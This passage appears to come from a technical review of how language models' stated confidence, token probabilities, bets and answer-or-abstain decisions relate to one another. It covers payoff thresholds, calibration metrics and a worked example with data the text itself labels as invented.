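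For each case, a model gave its probability that an event was true and made yes-or-no decisions in separate replies. Some decisions were bets that won *r* points if the event was true and lost 1 point if it was false, while declining scored 0. A bettor that values points linearly should accept when its probability is above 1/(*r* + 1), which is 20% for *r* = 4. Other prompts described the same decision without a bet, either by telling the model to act if the probability was at least 20% or by stating that missing a true case would be four times as bad as a false alarm. Comparing the responses showed whether the word "bet" and its payoffs changed the decision.

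The weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. This effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model, which also came closest to the thresholds it was supposed to follow. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could justify a higher threshold for bets. If so, applying the same correction for risk aversion to every model would distort the bets of those that don't need it.

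They also tested whether one belief could account for all of a model's replies. Their statistical model assigned each case a single hidden number between 0 and 1. The reported probability was a noisy reading of this number, and the chance of accepting a bet rose with the hidden number. They fitted these relationships on some cases, then estimated the hidden number in new cases from the probability questions alone and used it to predict the decisions. They also estimated it from the decisions alone and used it to predict the reported probabilities.

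For the strongest models, the predictions ranked the replies correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. A single stated probability recovered over 90% of this predictive performance. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions for any model. For weaker models, the predictions were less accurate and the stated probability summarized their behaviour less well.

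These results are much more encouraging than Pal and colleagues', but the task was easier. The models only had to accept or decline, the payoffs were simple, and there was no market price that might reflect other people's knowledge. The models also bet on patients, players and experiments rather than on their own answers. A model may report and use its beliefs about a patient consistently and still be bad at judging whether its own answer to a trivia question is right.

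### Why bets and stated confidence disagree

A model may accurately estimate how likely an answer is to be correct but miscalculate the stake. Such errors probably explain much of the distance in Pal and colleagues' results for the smaller models, which missed the best logarithmic stake even for a fair coin. They don't explain why better models bet on the wrong side, or why the thresholds were higher in Smolin and Wilder's bets, where the stake was fixed.

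A model forms its estimate while it writes, so different prompts or lines of reasoning may lead to different estimates. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each reason about the same case five times without giving a probability, then asked for the probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Decisions were also generally easier to predict from probabilities that followed the same reasoning than from those that followed different reasoning.

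Even a small change in context can alter an agent's choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, published in October 2026, inserted single sentences into an agent's reasoning about its next move on a grid. A neutral sentence that named no move changed the preferred move 9.6% of the time. A sentence saying that the agent's current choice was correct raised the average probability of that choice from 0.757 to 0.989. The paper also found that agents were less easily swayed towards their second choice when they were more confident in their first, though much of this was because they grew more confident as they reasoned.

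A betting prompt usually differs from a confidence prompt by much more than one sentence. In the examples they print, Pal and colleagues told their models to act as expert traders when betting but not when stating their confidence. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which applies de Finetti's test for sure losses to language models, recommends checking for consistency only within a single role, because it isn't clear that a model should give the same probabilities as a trader and as a weather forecaster. Even if the change of role is reasonable, a bet made in the new role may not show an analyst how sure the model was of its original answer.

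Variation between replies could alone reverse many bets. If two replies to the same prompt each have a standard deviation of 0.10, as in the diagnosis experiment, they typically differ by about 0.14. When a market price is within a few points of the model's stated confidence, a second estimate will often be on the other side of the price. But random variation can't explain models that bet the wrong way most of the time, so the betting prompt must also have shifted their estimates in a particular direction or led them to misapply the betting rule.

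If context is the cause, putting the confidence and the decision in the same conversation should bring them closer together. Pal and colleagues found some evidence of this in the test where a user disagreed with the model's answer. When they asked three smaller models to add their confidence to their first reply, the models became more likely to keep the answers they were sure of and give up the others. The average gain, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.19 when the researchers measured confidence by sampling but only 0.01 when they used token probabilities. The experiment also involved no bets.

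The remaining possibility is that a model's words, token probabilities and bets don't all reflect a single quantity. Researchers raised this possibility before they began offering models bets. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) compared the probabilities that twelve open-weight models stated for simple chance events with the models' token probabilities when completing text about those events. A model might say that each face of a die has a probability of 1/6, but when the researchers gave it an unfinished sentence ending "the die lands on face", its token probabilities strongly favored 1. They called these token probabilities the model's "revealed belief".

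That name is too strong, because a model that continues a text is predicting what a writer would put next, and writers don't choose numbers for imaginary dice at random. A higher probability for "1" than for "6" therefore doesn't imply that the model treats real dice as favouring 1. The experiment does show that token probabilities and stated probabilities can measure different things, so a bet needn't agree with both.

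Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that for the same answer, calibrated token probabilities were more closely tied to whether it was right, while stated confidence better predicted whether the model would later stand by it or abstain. Changing the internal activity specific to stated confidence in Gemma 4 also changed the model's later decisions to abstain. Stated confidence therefore has some connection to what a model does, even when it is a poor guide to accuracy. If bets depend on the same internal activity, they could agree with stated confidence and share its errors.

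Stated probabilities can also conflict with one another. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, report that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. If one statement follows from another, it can't be less likely to be true, so a model that accepted bets at both stated probabilities could be made to lose whatever the answers were. Common ways of improving calibration didn't reduce these conflicts. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou then trained a model with a penalty for probabilities that an opponent could exploit in this way. This made the model more coherent than training with the Brier score did, but they don't report whether its bets improved.

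Smolin and Wilder's success with a single hidden number may not contradict the idea that models have several kinds of confidence, because they left out token probabilities and analysed only replies the model wrote after reasoning about the case. A strong model can reach one estimate by reasoning and use it in everything it then writes, while the token probabilities of an immediate answer reflect something else. This would also explain why a single-letter reply, as in one of Pal and colleagues' measures, might differ from a bet the model had reasoned about at length.

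The evidence best supports the view that a model's beliefs depend on the context, and that weaker models also make calculation errors. A model that reasons well can work out a probability, state it when asked, and calculate its bet from that same probability. Any error in the probability then carries over to the bet, so close agreement between the two can't show that either is calibrated.

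## Answering or abstaining as a bet of fixed size

When a test awards a point for a right answer, takes points away for a wrong one and offers a fixed reward for "I don't know", every answer is a bet whose size the tester has set. The model only decides whether to take it. It can't miscalculate a stake, but an analyst can learn from each decision only whether the model's probability of being right is above or below a threshold.

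### The threshold

Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong one cost *w* points and an abstention earn *a*. A bettor that is right with probability *p* expects *p* − (1 − *p*)*w* from answering. This is more than *a* when

$$p > \frac{a+w}{1+w}$$

With *a* = 0.4 and *w* = 1, the threshold is 1.4/2 = 0.7. A bettor that is 65% sure the Treaty of Tordesillas dates from 1494 expects 0.30 points from answering, so it should abstain and take the 0.4. At 75% it expects 0.50 and should answer.

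If abstaining earns nothing, the threshold is *w*/(1 + *w*), which is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 and 0.75 for a penalty of 3. If wrong answers also carry no penalty, the threshold is zero and even a blind guess is worth making. Most tests of language models use this scoring. Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged.

The formula assumes that the bettor values points linearly. A bettor that gives losses twice the weight of gains acts as if *w* were 2, which raises the threshold in the example from 0.7 to 0.8. The researcher can remove the losses by adding one point to every payoff, so that a right answer earns 2, an abstention 1.4 and a wrong answer 0. This leaves the formula's threshold at 0.7.

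### Bracketing a probability

Several penalties can locate *p* more closely. Suppose a researcher asks for the treaty's date in five separate conversations, with no reward for abstaining.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.25 | Answers 1494 |
| 1 | 0.50 | Answers 1494 |
| 3 | 0.75 | Answers 1494 |
| 9 | 0.90 | Abstains |
| 19 | 0.95 | Abstains |

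The model's probability is between 0.75 and 0.90. The researcher can get a narrower range from the same number of questions by choosing each penalty based on the last reply. To test a threshold *t*, the researcher sets the penalty to *t*/(1 − *t*). If each threshold is in the middle of the remaining range, five questions narrow the range to a width of about 0.03.

A model that answers at all five penalties may be more than 95% sure, or it may be ignoring the penalties. Telling these cases apart takes many questions. If the model is well calibrated and follows the payoffs, at least 95% of the answers it gives at a penalty of 19 should be right.

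Suppose the model answers at a penalty of 9 but abstains at a penalty of 1. Its probability would have to be both at least 0.9 and at most 0.5. No attitude to risk can explain this, because the bet at a penalty of 1 gains the same if the answer is right and loses less if it is wrong. The model's replies may vary at random, or the harsher penalty may have made it reason for longer and become more confident. It may also have had a different answer in mind each time. Repeating the question at each penalty helps to separate these explanations. If the model answers less often as the penalty rises, the researcher can estimate *p* from the penalty at which it answers half the time.

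### Raising the penalty

Bracketing works only if models respond to the penalty. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) with ten models, the newest being Gemini 3 Flash, released in December 2025. Under the scoring rule in the prompt, models earned 1 point for a right answer and nothing for abstaining, and the penalty for a wrong answer varied from 0.1 to 100 points. The models also stated their confidence. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam, a set so hard that most of the models were usually wrong.

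Wang and colleagues report that the models almost never abstained, even at extreme penalties, and that their stated confidence stayed about the same as the penalty rose. The table gives results for six of the models on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. Scores are divided by 1 + *w* to make different penalties comparable. A model that always abstained would score 0.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit its confidence | Score | Score if it had followed its confidence |
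|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.91 | 15% | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.76 | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 0.94 | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Every model would have scored higher by following its stated confidence, but all ten would still have scored lower than by always abstaining. The models stated far too much confidence in wrong answers, so they would have given many of those answers even under the right rule for when to abstain.

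The percentages in the third column count small and large departures from the rule equally. When Qwen3-Next broke the rule, its stated confidence was on average about 5 percentage points from the threshold. For GPT-5 nano the distance was about 46 points, which is much clearer evidence that the model wasn't acting on its stated confidence.

The models' decisions matched their confidence well at penalties up to 5 but much less well at 10 and above. Wang and colleagues describe this as a shift into unstable behaviour, but a model that always answers would produce the same pattern. If such a model states a confidence of 0.89, answering is the right decision only at penalties up to about 8.

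GPT-5 mini may be a partial exception to the finding that models rarely abstain. Its stated confidence and calibration error suggest that about 9% of its answers were right. If it had answered every question at that accuracy, it would have scored −0.82 or lower, so its actual score implies that it abstained on perhaps a third of them.

The prompt could have discouraged abstention, because it mentioned "ABSTAIN" in the scoring rule but then told the model to provide its best answer. In a second version, the researchers added that the model should use its confidence to decide and abstain if it wasn't confident enough. This hardly changed the results, but the second version still included the instruction to provide a best answer.

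### Paying for "I don't know"

A researcher can also raise the threshold by increasing the reward for abstaining. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *I-CALM* with GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The model either gave an answer and its confidence or replied "I don't know". When it abstained, it also had to give its best guess, which shows whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer.

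The table gives the share of questions the model answered under each set of payoffs, with 1 point for a right answer throughout.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None mentioned | 0.0 | 87.8% |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 76.7% |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 76.4% |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 73.5% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 73.7% |
| 1 | None mentioned | 0.5 | 84.8% |
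| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 68.8% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 68.9% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 68.2% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 64.8% |

Mentioning a reward of 0.2 reduced the share of questions answered by 11 percentage points without a penalty and by 16 with one. Raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.8 lowered that share by only another 3 or 4 points. GPT-4o mini was about as insensitive to the size of the reward.

The model also answered more questions at a threshold of 0.8 without a penalty than at a threshold of 0.6 with one. Loss aversion could explain this only if the model weighted losses more than three times as heavily as gains, which is about twice the highest estimate from language models' lottery choices. It seems more likely that the model responded to the mention of a penalty or a reward and largely ignored the amounts.

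GPT-5 mini's spread of stated confidence and its replies to extreme payoffs rule out another explanation, that moving the threshold made little difference because the model was nearly certain, one way or the other, about every question. With a penalty of 100 and a reward of 0.4, the threshold is 0.994, yet the model answered 69.4% of the questions, about the same as with a penalty of 1. When "I don't know" earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, abstaining was always better, but the error rates that Zong and colleagues report imply that the model still answered about 43% of the questions.

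Its decisions did carry information about correctness. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and a reward of 0.4 for abstaining, it abstained on 48% of the questions it would have got wrong and on only 10% of those it would have got right. But only 58% of the answers it gave were right, and answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was at least 70%. It earned about 3,400 points, less than the roughly 5,700 it would have earned by replying "I don't know" to every question.

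Other parts of the prompt had larger effects than the size of the reward. Zong and colleagues added five general principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. With the same payoffs, the model answered 56.4% of questions, down from 68.9%, and its total score rose to about 4,800 points. When they kept the principles but stopped asking for confidence, it answered only 25%. They consider this too cautious, since the model withheld more right answers. But it earned more under the announced payoffs, about 0.42 points per question, up from 0.34.

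Using GPT-5 mini's decisions to bracket its probabilities would give misleading results. The model kept giving most of its answers at a penalty of 100, so it would appear to be more than 99% sure of them. Its abstentions still help to rank the answers, but the payoffs don't show where its threshold is.

### Applying the threshold from outside

If a model doesn't respond properly to payoffs, a program can decide for it by comparing its stated confidence with the threshold. *BAS* introduces the Behavioral Alignment Score, which measures how well this would work for users with different tolerances for error. A user with threshold *t* gains 1 point from a right answer, loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points from a wrong one and gets nothing if the model abstains. The program gives the answer whenever the model's stated confidence *s* is at least *t*.

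The score averages the result over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The program answers only at thresholds up to *s*, so a right answer contributes *s*. A wrong one contributes

$$-\int_0^s \frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s + \ln(1-s)$$

A wrong answer scores −1.40 at confidence 0.9 and −3.62 at confidence 0.99. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the expected score is *s* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *s*), which is highest at *s* = *p*. The score, which is built from answer-or-abstain bets at every possible penalty, is therefore a proper scoring rule.

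*BAS* reports results for twelve models from 2024 and 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3 and GPT-4o. All twelve scored between 0.39 and 0.76 on multiple-choice medical questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, all their scores were negative, from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o mini. On those questions, a user with no particular threshold in mind would have been better off with no answers than with a program that relied on the models' confidence.

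The score picks up rare, extreme mistakes that the usual measures miss. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had nearly the same calibration error (68.1% and 68.8%) and ranked their answers about equally well. But Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 1.

Recalibration removed most of the losses. The researchers used a separate set of questions to measure how often answers at each confidence level were right, then adjusted the stated confidence to match. GPT-4o mini's score rose from −3.86 to 0.001, almost exactly what it would get by never answering. It was right on only 9% of the questions, so well-calibrated confidence would have led it to abstain at nearly every threshold.

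The Behavioral Alignment Score assumes that the decision to answer or abstain follows from the model's stated confidence. It measures how useful that confidence would be to someone else, without requiring the model to decide whether to answer.

### What makes a model abstain

A model that ignores payoffs may still abstain on the questions where its confidence is lowest. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, examined abstention in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions with four options, and the researchers recorded its token probabilities and stated confidence. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt set no payoffs but included the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry."

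The researchers estimated each model's threshold, the confidence at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain, from its behaviour. Confidence from the first round predicted abstention in the second. Its effect was roughly ten times as large as those of the alternatives they tested, such as the question's content. Stated confidence helped predict abstention even after they accounted for token probabilities, although it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. They left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

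To test for cause and effect, the researchers used activation steering, changing the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B as it read 500 of the questions. They calculated the average difference in activity between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted a scaled version of it. The model abstained less when they added it and more when they subtracted it. Using a statistical analysis, they attributed most of the effect to a change in confidence and less to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision.

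This result is less surprising than it sounds because the researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probabilities of the best answer and the abstention option, so the activity they added already reflected a preference for answering over abstaining. The experiment shows that this activity affects the decision, but not that it represents the model's probability of being right.

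In a final experiment, the researchers told the models to choose an answer, rate their confidence and abstain if the rating was below a given threshold. Changing the threshold changed how often the models abstained, so models can follow an explicit rule about confidence, which is easier than working out the threshold from payoffs. But the decision then depends on a rating the prompt has just asked for, so it adds little independent evidence of what the model believes.

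### Knowledge or commitment

Kumaran's later study, from June 2026, examined what stated confidence measures. A model answered a question and rated its confidence without being told that another decision would follow. It then received its answer again and chose whether to show it to an imaginary user or reply "I don't know". The study used four models without reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, and four with reasoning, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.

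Kumaran calculated two AUROCs for each confidence measure, one for predicting whether the model would stand by its answer and one for predicting whether the answer was right. Across 46 combinations of model, questions and prompt, stated confidence predicted the model's decision better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 on average. Calibrated token probabilities predicted both about equally well on average. In the models without reasoning, token probabilities predicted correctness better than stated confidence did.

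The difference of 0.16 isn't enough to show that stated confidence measures something other than belief. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, its probabilities are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and it stands by an answer whenever its probability is above 0.75. Its confidence would predict its decisions with an AUROC of 1 but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.72, because some answers with a 90% chance of being right are wrong and some with a 60% chance are right. With a sharp threshold, even a calibrated probability predicts the decision better than it predicts correctness, though the gap shrinks if the model applies the threshold less strictly.

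Kumaran tests for this problem by removing the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but had no consistent relation to correctness (median 0.49). When he instead removed the part of the token probabilities that stated confidence could predict, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and the decision (0.63). He concludes that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to commit to an answer, separate from the evidence that it is right.

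Gemma 4's internal activity showed a similar pattern. A simple classifier used the model's internal state from just after it had answered, before it was told it could abstain. The classifier predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only about 0.66. Some difference is expected here too, because the decision depends on the model's state, while correctness also depends on facts the model may lack.

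Mistaken beliefs can also explain Kumaran's results. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) contrasts two accounts of stated confidence. Stated confidence may repeat the information in the token probabilities, or it may come from a further evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. A model that makes this further evaluation can make new errors. For example, it might overrate answers that contain a precise date. It would then state high confidence in those answers and stand by them, although they were right no more often than the others. Its stated confidence would predict its decision but not whether the answer was correct, as Kumaran found, because the model would be acting on a false belief about its accuracy.

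Varying the payoffs could help separate the two explanations. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer should make a model less willing to answer 1494 without changing its belief about whether 1494 is right. A measure of readiness to commit should therefore fall as the penalty rises. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, stated confidence did not change with the penalty, but neither did the models' decisions, so the result fits either explanation. The test needs models that respond to payoffs, so GPT-5.6 Terra, which came close to the right thresholds in Smolin and Wilder's bets, is a better candidate than the models Wang and colleagues tested.

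## Running and checking a betting measurement

Several experiments are hard to interpret because of how the researchers offered the bet. Some prompts left out the payoffs, some let earlier wins and losses affect later stakes, and some changed the model's answer. A careful procedure avoids most of these problems, and a few control tests can show whether reading the stakes as probabilities is justified.

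### The procedure

The researcher first asks the question without mentioning a bet and records the answer, because models can change their answers when a prompt mentions risk. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 tasks with two possible answers, such as judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. When the prompt described one of the answers as risky, all three models gave it less often.

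The researcher then opens a new conversation, shows the model the question and its recorded answer, and asks for a stake. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* used this layout to ask for stated confidence, and labelled the answer as the model's own previous one. The label should be the same in the betting and confidence prompts, since models are more confident in answers presented as their own. The new conversation leaves out the model's reasoning, but the researcher can copy that reasoning into both prompts.

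The betting prompt states the payoff rule, the cap, the bankroll and what the model should maximize, because converting the stake to a probability depends on all four. For a quadratic bet with a cap of 100, the prompt can list the gain and loss at every stake (for example, a stake of 70 gains 91 points or loses 49) and tell the model to maximize its average points. A full list is safer than a single worked example, which might suggest a particular stake.

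Each question starts with a new conversation and a full bankroll, so that earlier results can't influence the stake. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, play a slot machine with a starting balance of $100 and a constant 30% chance of winning. The models raised the share of their balance that they bet by an average of 58% after one loss and 28% after one win, counting decreases as zero. Part of the increase after a loss is automatic, because the balance shrinks, but when the bet was fixed at $10, the share rose by only 10%. An analyst who read these shares as probabilities would have inferred a change in confidence even though the odds had stayed the same.

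The prompt also shouldn't invite the model to set its own target. Lee and colleagues ran an investment game with the same models, and inviting them to set their own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. Telling them to maximize their reward had no such effect.

The researcher asks for the model's stated confidence in another new conversation, because a model that gives its stake and its confidence in one reply can make them match. To get a number that a program can read, Pal and colleagues let the model finish its analysis, then asked it to restate its probability in a fixed format. A researcher can do the same with stakes.

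Finally, the researcher records every refusal and invalid stake. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on 200 four-option questions. It scored refusals and unreadable replies as random guesses with 25% confidence, since leaving them out would inflate the score of a model that refuses the hardest questions. But a refusal doesn't always mean doubt, and many of the refusals came on questions about a particular word in a well-known book, mostly because the models declined to reproduce copyrighted text. It is therefore best to record refusals separately from stakes of zero and to report the results with and without the refusals.

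A program should check that stakes stay within the limits. Todasco recommends this because some of his models overspent their bankrolls. He had to replace one model, Kimi K2, because it never produced valid output in the betting condition. A report should mention such replacements, since the models that can complete a betting task may not be typical.

### Bets on known probabilities

A researcher can check whether a model can size a bet at all by offering it a bet on an event of known probability, such as drawing a red ball from a bag of 100 balls. The table shows what three kinds of bettor would stake at even odds if the bankroll and the maximum bet were both 100 points and there were no minimum.

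| Red balls | Maximizes average points | Kelly rule | Treats the stake as a confidence rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 60 | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| 70 | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| 90 | 100 | 80 | 90 |

The model's stakes show which conversion, if any, is appropriate. The bag with 40 red balls is especially useful because a bettor trying to earn more points should stake nothing on red. The test needs several different probabilities because a model could pass Pal and colleagues' fair-coin check just by buying the cheaper side.

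In a harder test, the researcher knows the probability but the model has to estimate it. The life-expectancy questions of Michael and colleagues would work if the model bet instead of stating a probability. Life tables give the correct value for each bet, so the researcher doesn't have to average over many outcomes.

These questions also show whether a model's confidence falls as questions get harder. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rose as the best achievable probability fell. The slope was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, whose stated confidence barely changed with difficulty, and 0.092 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model like Claude Haiku 3 might size its bets correctly when given the number of red balls but still stake the same amount on easy and hard questions.

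### Changing the terms of the bet

The researcher next changes the terms of the bet while keeping the question and answer the same. The implied probability should stay the same, but the stake sometimes should not. Take a Kelly bettor with 100 points that is 70% sure the Treaty of Tordesillas dates from 1494:

- If the points become dollars or tokens, it should still stake 40.
- If the bankroll and the cap both double to 200, it should stake 80.
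- If the odds change from even to 3 to 1, it should stake 60.
- If the prompt is reworded without changing the payoffs, it should still stake 40.

The bankroll and the cap should change together. If only the cap rises, a Kelly bettor that was staking less than the old cap still stakes the same amount, so its stake as a fraction of the cap falls even though nothing is wrong with its betting.

A model that stakes 70 whatever the odds is probably giving a confidence rating. Wang and colleagues found that raising the penalty for a wrong answer didn't much change the level or calibration of stated confidence. They regard this stability as desirable, and it is for stated confidence, but for a stake it would suggest that the model was ignoring the payoffs.

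### Betting against the answer

The researcher can also ask for a bet that the answer is wrong, in a separate conversation with its own bankroll. The probabilities implied by the two bets should add up to one. Under the quadratic rule, a bettor that is 70% sure of the answer 1494 and values points linearly should stake 70 on it being right and 30 on it being wrong.

Even a perfectly consistent bettor can fail this test at even odds. A Kelly bettor that is 70% sure stakes 40 points on being right and nothing on being wrong. The inverse Kelly formula converts these stakes to 0.70 and 0.50, which add up to 1.20 because a stake of zero only implies a probability of at most 0.50. Longer odds solve this. At 9 to 1 for both bets, the same bettor should stake 67 points on being right and 22 on being wrong, which convert to 0.70 and 0.30. The test then works for any probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

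No published experiment discussed here applied this test to stakes, but Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, applied it to probabilities. They used 160 texts, each belonging to exactly one of three categories. For each text, they asked whether each category applied and, separately, whether it did *not* apply, which gave 480 pairs of questions. The error for a pair is |*s* + *n* − 1|, where *s* is the probability of "yes" to the first question and *n* is the probability of "yes" to the second.

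The average error was 0.064 for Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. For Qwen3.8-27B it was 0.122 when the model stated its probabilities and 0.293 when the researchers used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its first token. In 196 pairs, Qwen's token probability was higher for "no" than for "yes" on both a statement and its opposite. Qwen's token probabilities were also too low when the question asked whether one of the other two categories applied, so the word "not" wasn't the only cause. For the treaty, a researcher could similarly offer one bet that 1494 is wrong and another that some other year is right.

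Some of the error is only variation between replies. Li and colleagues therefore asked Jev every question twice and calculated how large the error would be if random variation were the only cause:

$$\text{noise floor} = \text{average of } \frac{\bigl|(s_1 - s_2) + (n_1 - n_2)\bigr|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The subscripts mark the two repetitions. Jev's actual error was about five times this figure, so its answers really were inconsistent. A researcher who changes the cap or the wording should likewise have the model place each bet at least twice under the same terms, to learn how much the stakes vary without any change.

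The simple error treats all gaps alike, although a gap matters more near certainty. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) instead calculates how much a trader could gain for certain, under a logarithmic score, by correcting the two probabilities. If the bets imply a probability *a* that the answer is right and *b* that it is wrong, the gain is

$$-2\ln\Bigl(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\Bigr)$$

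The gain is zero when *a* + *b* = 1. The pairs (0.50, 0.60) and (0.99, 0.11) both add up to 1.10, but the gain is 0.010 for the first and 0.057 for the second.

### Learning the conversion from data

If a model fails these tests, its stakes may still be useful. The researcher can measure how often answers at each stake were right and use those frequencies to convert future stakes. The usual method is to fit a curve that never falls as the stake rises. For a stake fraction *f*, with σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), two common curves are

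$$\text{logistic: } p = \sigma(\alpha + \beta f) \qquad \text{beta: } p = \sigma\bigl(a\ln f - b\ln(1-f) + c\bigr)$$

The researcher chooses the constants that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, notes that the beta curve can leave the numbers unchanged, as it should if they are already calibrated. When *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, the curve gives *p* = *f*. But ln(1 − *f*) is infinite when *f* = 1 and ln *f* is infinite when *f* = 0, so the researcher has to replace stakes of 1 and 0 with values such as 0.99 and 0.01.

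Isotonic regression assumes no particular shape. It starts with the accuracy at each stake. Wherever a larger stake has a lower accuracy than a smaller one, it merges the two and uses their combined accuracy. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes the result as a series of flat steps.

The researcher must test the curve on questions that weren't used to fit it, because any flexible curve will closely match the data it was fitted to. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fitted curves to half of the stated confidences from two small models and tested them on the other half. For Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA, the calibration error fell from 0.568 to 0.008 with a logistic curve and to 0.075 with isotonic regression. The logistic curve did better than isotonic regression in all four comparisons the paper reports. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that 50 examples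 were enough for a large improvement on mathematical questions, but that curves didn't always transfer well to other question sets or models. A researcher should therefore expect to refit the curve after changing the model, the questions or the terms of the bet.

A researcher who fits a curve gives up the model's own claim about how likely its answer is to be correct. Suppose a model stakes 70 and the curve converts this to 0.58, because past answers with that stake were right 58% of the time. The 0.58 is the researcher's prediction based on the stake, as it could be based on the answer's length, and not a belief the model expressed. The fitted numbers also can't show whether the model is overconfident, since fitting removes any overconfidence from them.

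Fitting a calibration curve can also leave nearly the same confidence for every answer. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found that logistic and beta curves often reduced calibration error from more than 0.4 to less than 0.03, but tended to do so by moving every confidence close to the average accuracy.

### A worked example

The data in this example are invented. A model answers 400 questions and bets on each answer at even odds. It gets a new bankroll of 100 points for each question and can bet up to the full 100. The researcher fits a logistic curve to 200 of the questions and tests it on the other 200.

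| Stake | Right answers, fitting set | Right answers, test set | Stake over cap | Inverse Kelly | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 of 30 | 8 of 20 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| 60 | 20 of 40 | 24 of 50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 40 of 60 | 36 of 50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 56 of 70 | 60 of 80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The fitted curve is *p* = σ(−2.08 + 3.47*f*). It matches the fitting set exactly because the odds of a right answer in the invented data double with every 20 points staked, but a curve fitted to real data would not match exactly.

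To calculate the calibration error on the test set, the researcher treats each stake as one bin. The accuracies are 0.40, 0.48, 0.72 and 0.75, so the error for stake over cap is

$$\frac{20(0) + 50(0.12) + 50(0.08) + 80(0.25)}{200} = 0.15$$

Two-thirds of this error comes from the full stakes. Stakes often bunch at the cap, so full stakes should have their own bin. Michael and colleagues did the same for answers with a stated confidence of exactly 1.

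To compute AUROC, the researcher compares each of the 128 right answers with each of the 72 wrong ones, making 9,216 pairs. The right answer has the larger stake in 4,776 pairs, and the stakes are equal in 2,424. Counting each tie as half a win gives an AUROC of (4,776 + 1,212)/9,216 = 0.65.

| Conversion | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake over cap | 0.150 | 0.242 | 0.65 |
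| Inverse Kelly | 0.255 | 0.280 | 0.65 |
| Fitted curve | 0.045 | 0.214 | 0.65 |
| 0.63 for every answer | 0.010 | 0.231 | 0.50 |

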